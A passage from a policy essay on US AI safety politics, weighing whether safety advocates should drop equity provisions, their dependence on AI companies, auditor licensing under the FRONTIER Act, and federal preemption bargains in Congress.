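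The alliance's breadth also weakens a simple version of the bundling claim. Leicht writes that the alliance includes people who would have been on the editorial board of Breitbart News, the right-wing site, in 2016. They were willing to work with civil rights groups against preemption. However, these conservatives only had to agree on what to block, which is easier than agreeing on what to pass, and they never had to vote for an equity provision.

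### Closer to the companies

Keeping away from the left could also make safety advocates more dependent on AI companies. Miller, who is on the right, already thinks bad actors in the industry are manipulating the advocates. The two groups do have close ties. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the frontier laws in New York and Illinois, according to Broadband Breakfast's preview of the coming Congress. Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies to become a major source of political money for AI safety once those companies go public. Ball's bargain would also have given the industry preemption, which it had wanted for years, in exchange for documents that most developers already wrote.

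Supporters of separation can reply that closeness to the left does not protect safety groups from donors' influence, because the money comes from the same donors whichever allies the groups choose. Public First, the political network that Anthropic helps to fund, has links to ARI, which ran the advertisements against Trahan and sided with progressive groups against preemption. Leicht proposes spreading the money among many organisations with different views so that no single company's preferences dominate. That would reduce the influence of any one donor, but not the influence of AI companies' employees as a group.

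The bills themselves contain a better safeguard. Under the FRONTIER Act, a government official would set minimum standards for safety plans and license the auditors, so developers could not simply evaluate their own work. Bullock noticed that the earlier draft didn't make clear what a developer had to do if an auditor found its precautions inadequate. Trahan's November outline would let officials order corrections. Advocates who had become too close to the industry would be unlikely to insist on that power.

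### Would opponents attack what is left?

If industry and its allies oppose any binding rule, dropping equity from safety proposals will not win them over. New York's RAISE Act is an example. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht says that people generally saw the law and its author, Alex Bores, as reasonable and moderate, yet Leading the Future made Bores its main target. That convinced many of the group's opponents that it had no interest in compromise. The White House's treatment of Utah's bill also suggests opposition to any binding rule.

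People who favour a deal answer that they don't need to win over every opponent. Obernolte supported a moratorium with no federal rules in 2025 and endorsed mandatory audits in 2026. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. Leicht adds that critics will find it harder to dismiss safety as a left-wing cause as more security officials take it up. His example is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and "doesn't really read as an Effective Altruist".

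This reply is stronger than it was in 2025, but the absence of equity doesn't seem to be the reason. Obernolte found a Democratic partner after Mythos had shown what a frontier model could do to computer security. He also got preemption, which he had wanted all along. Roy, a conservative, opposed the deal because of the preemption clause. Trahan's floor removes most of that preemption, so whether Obernolte supports it will show how much he was willing to accept for safety alone.
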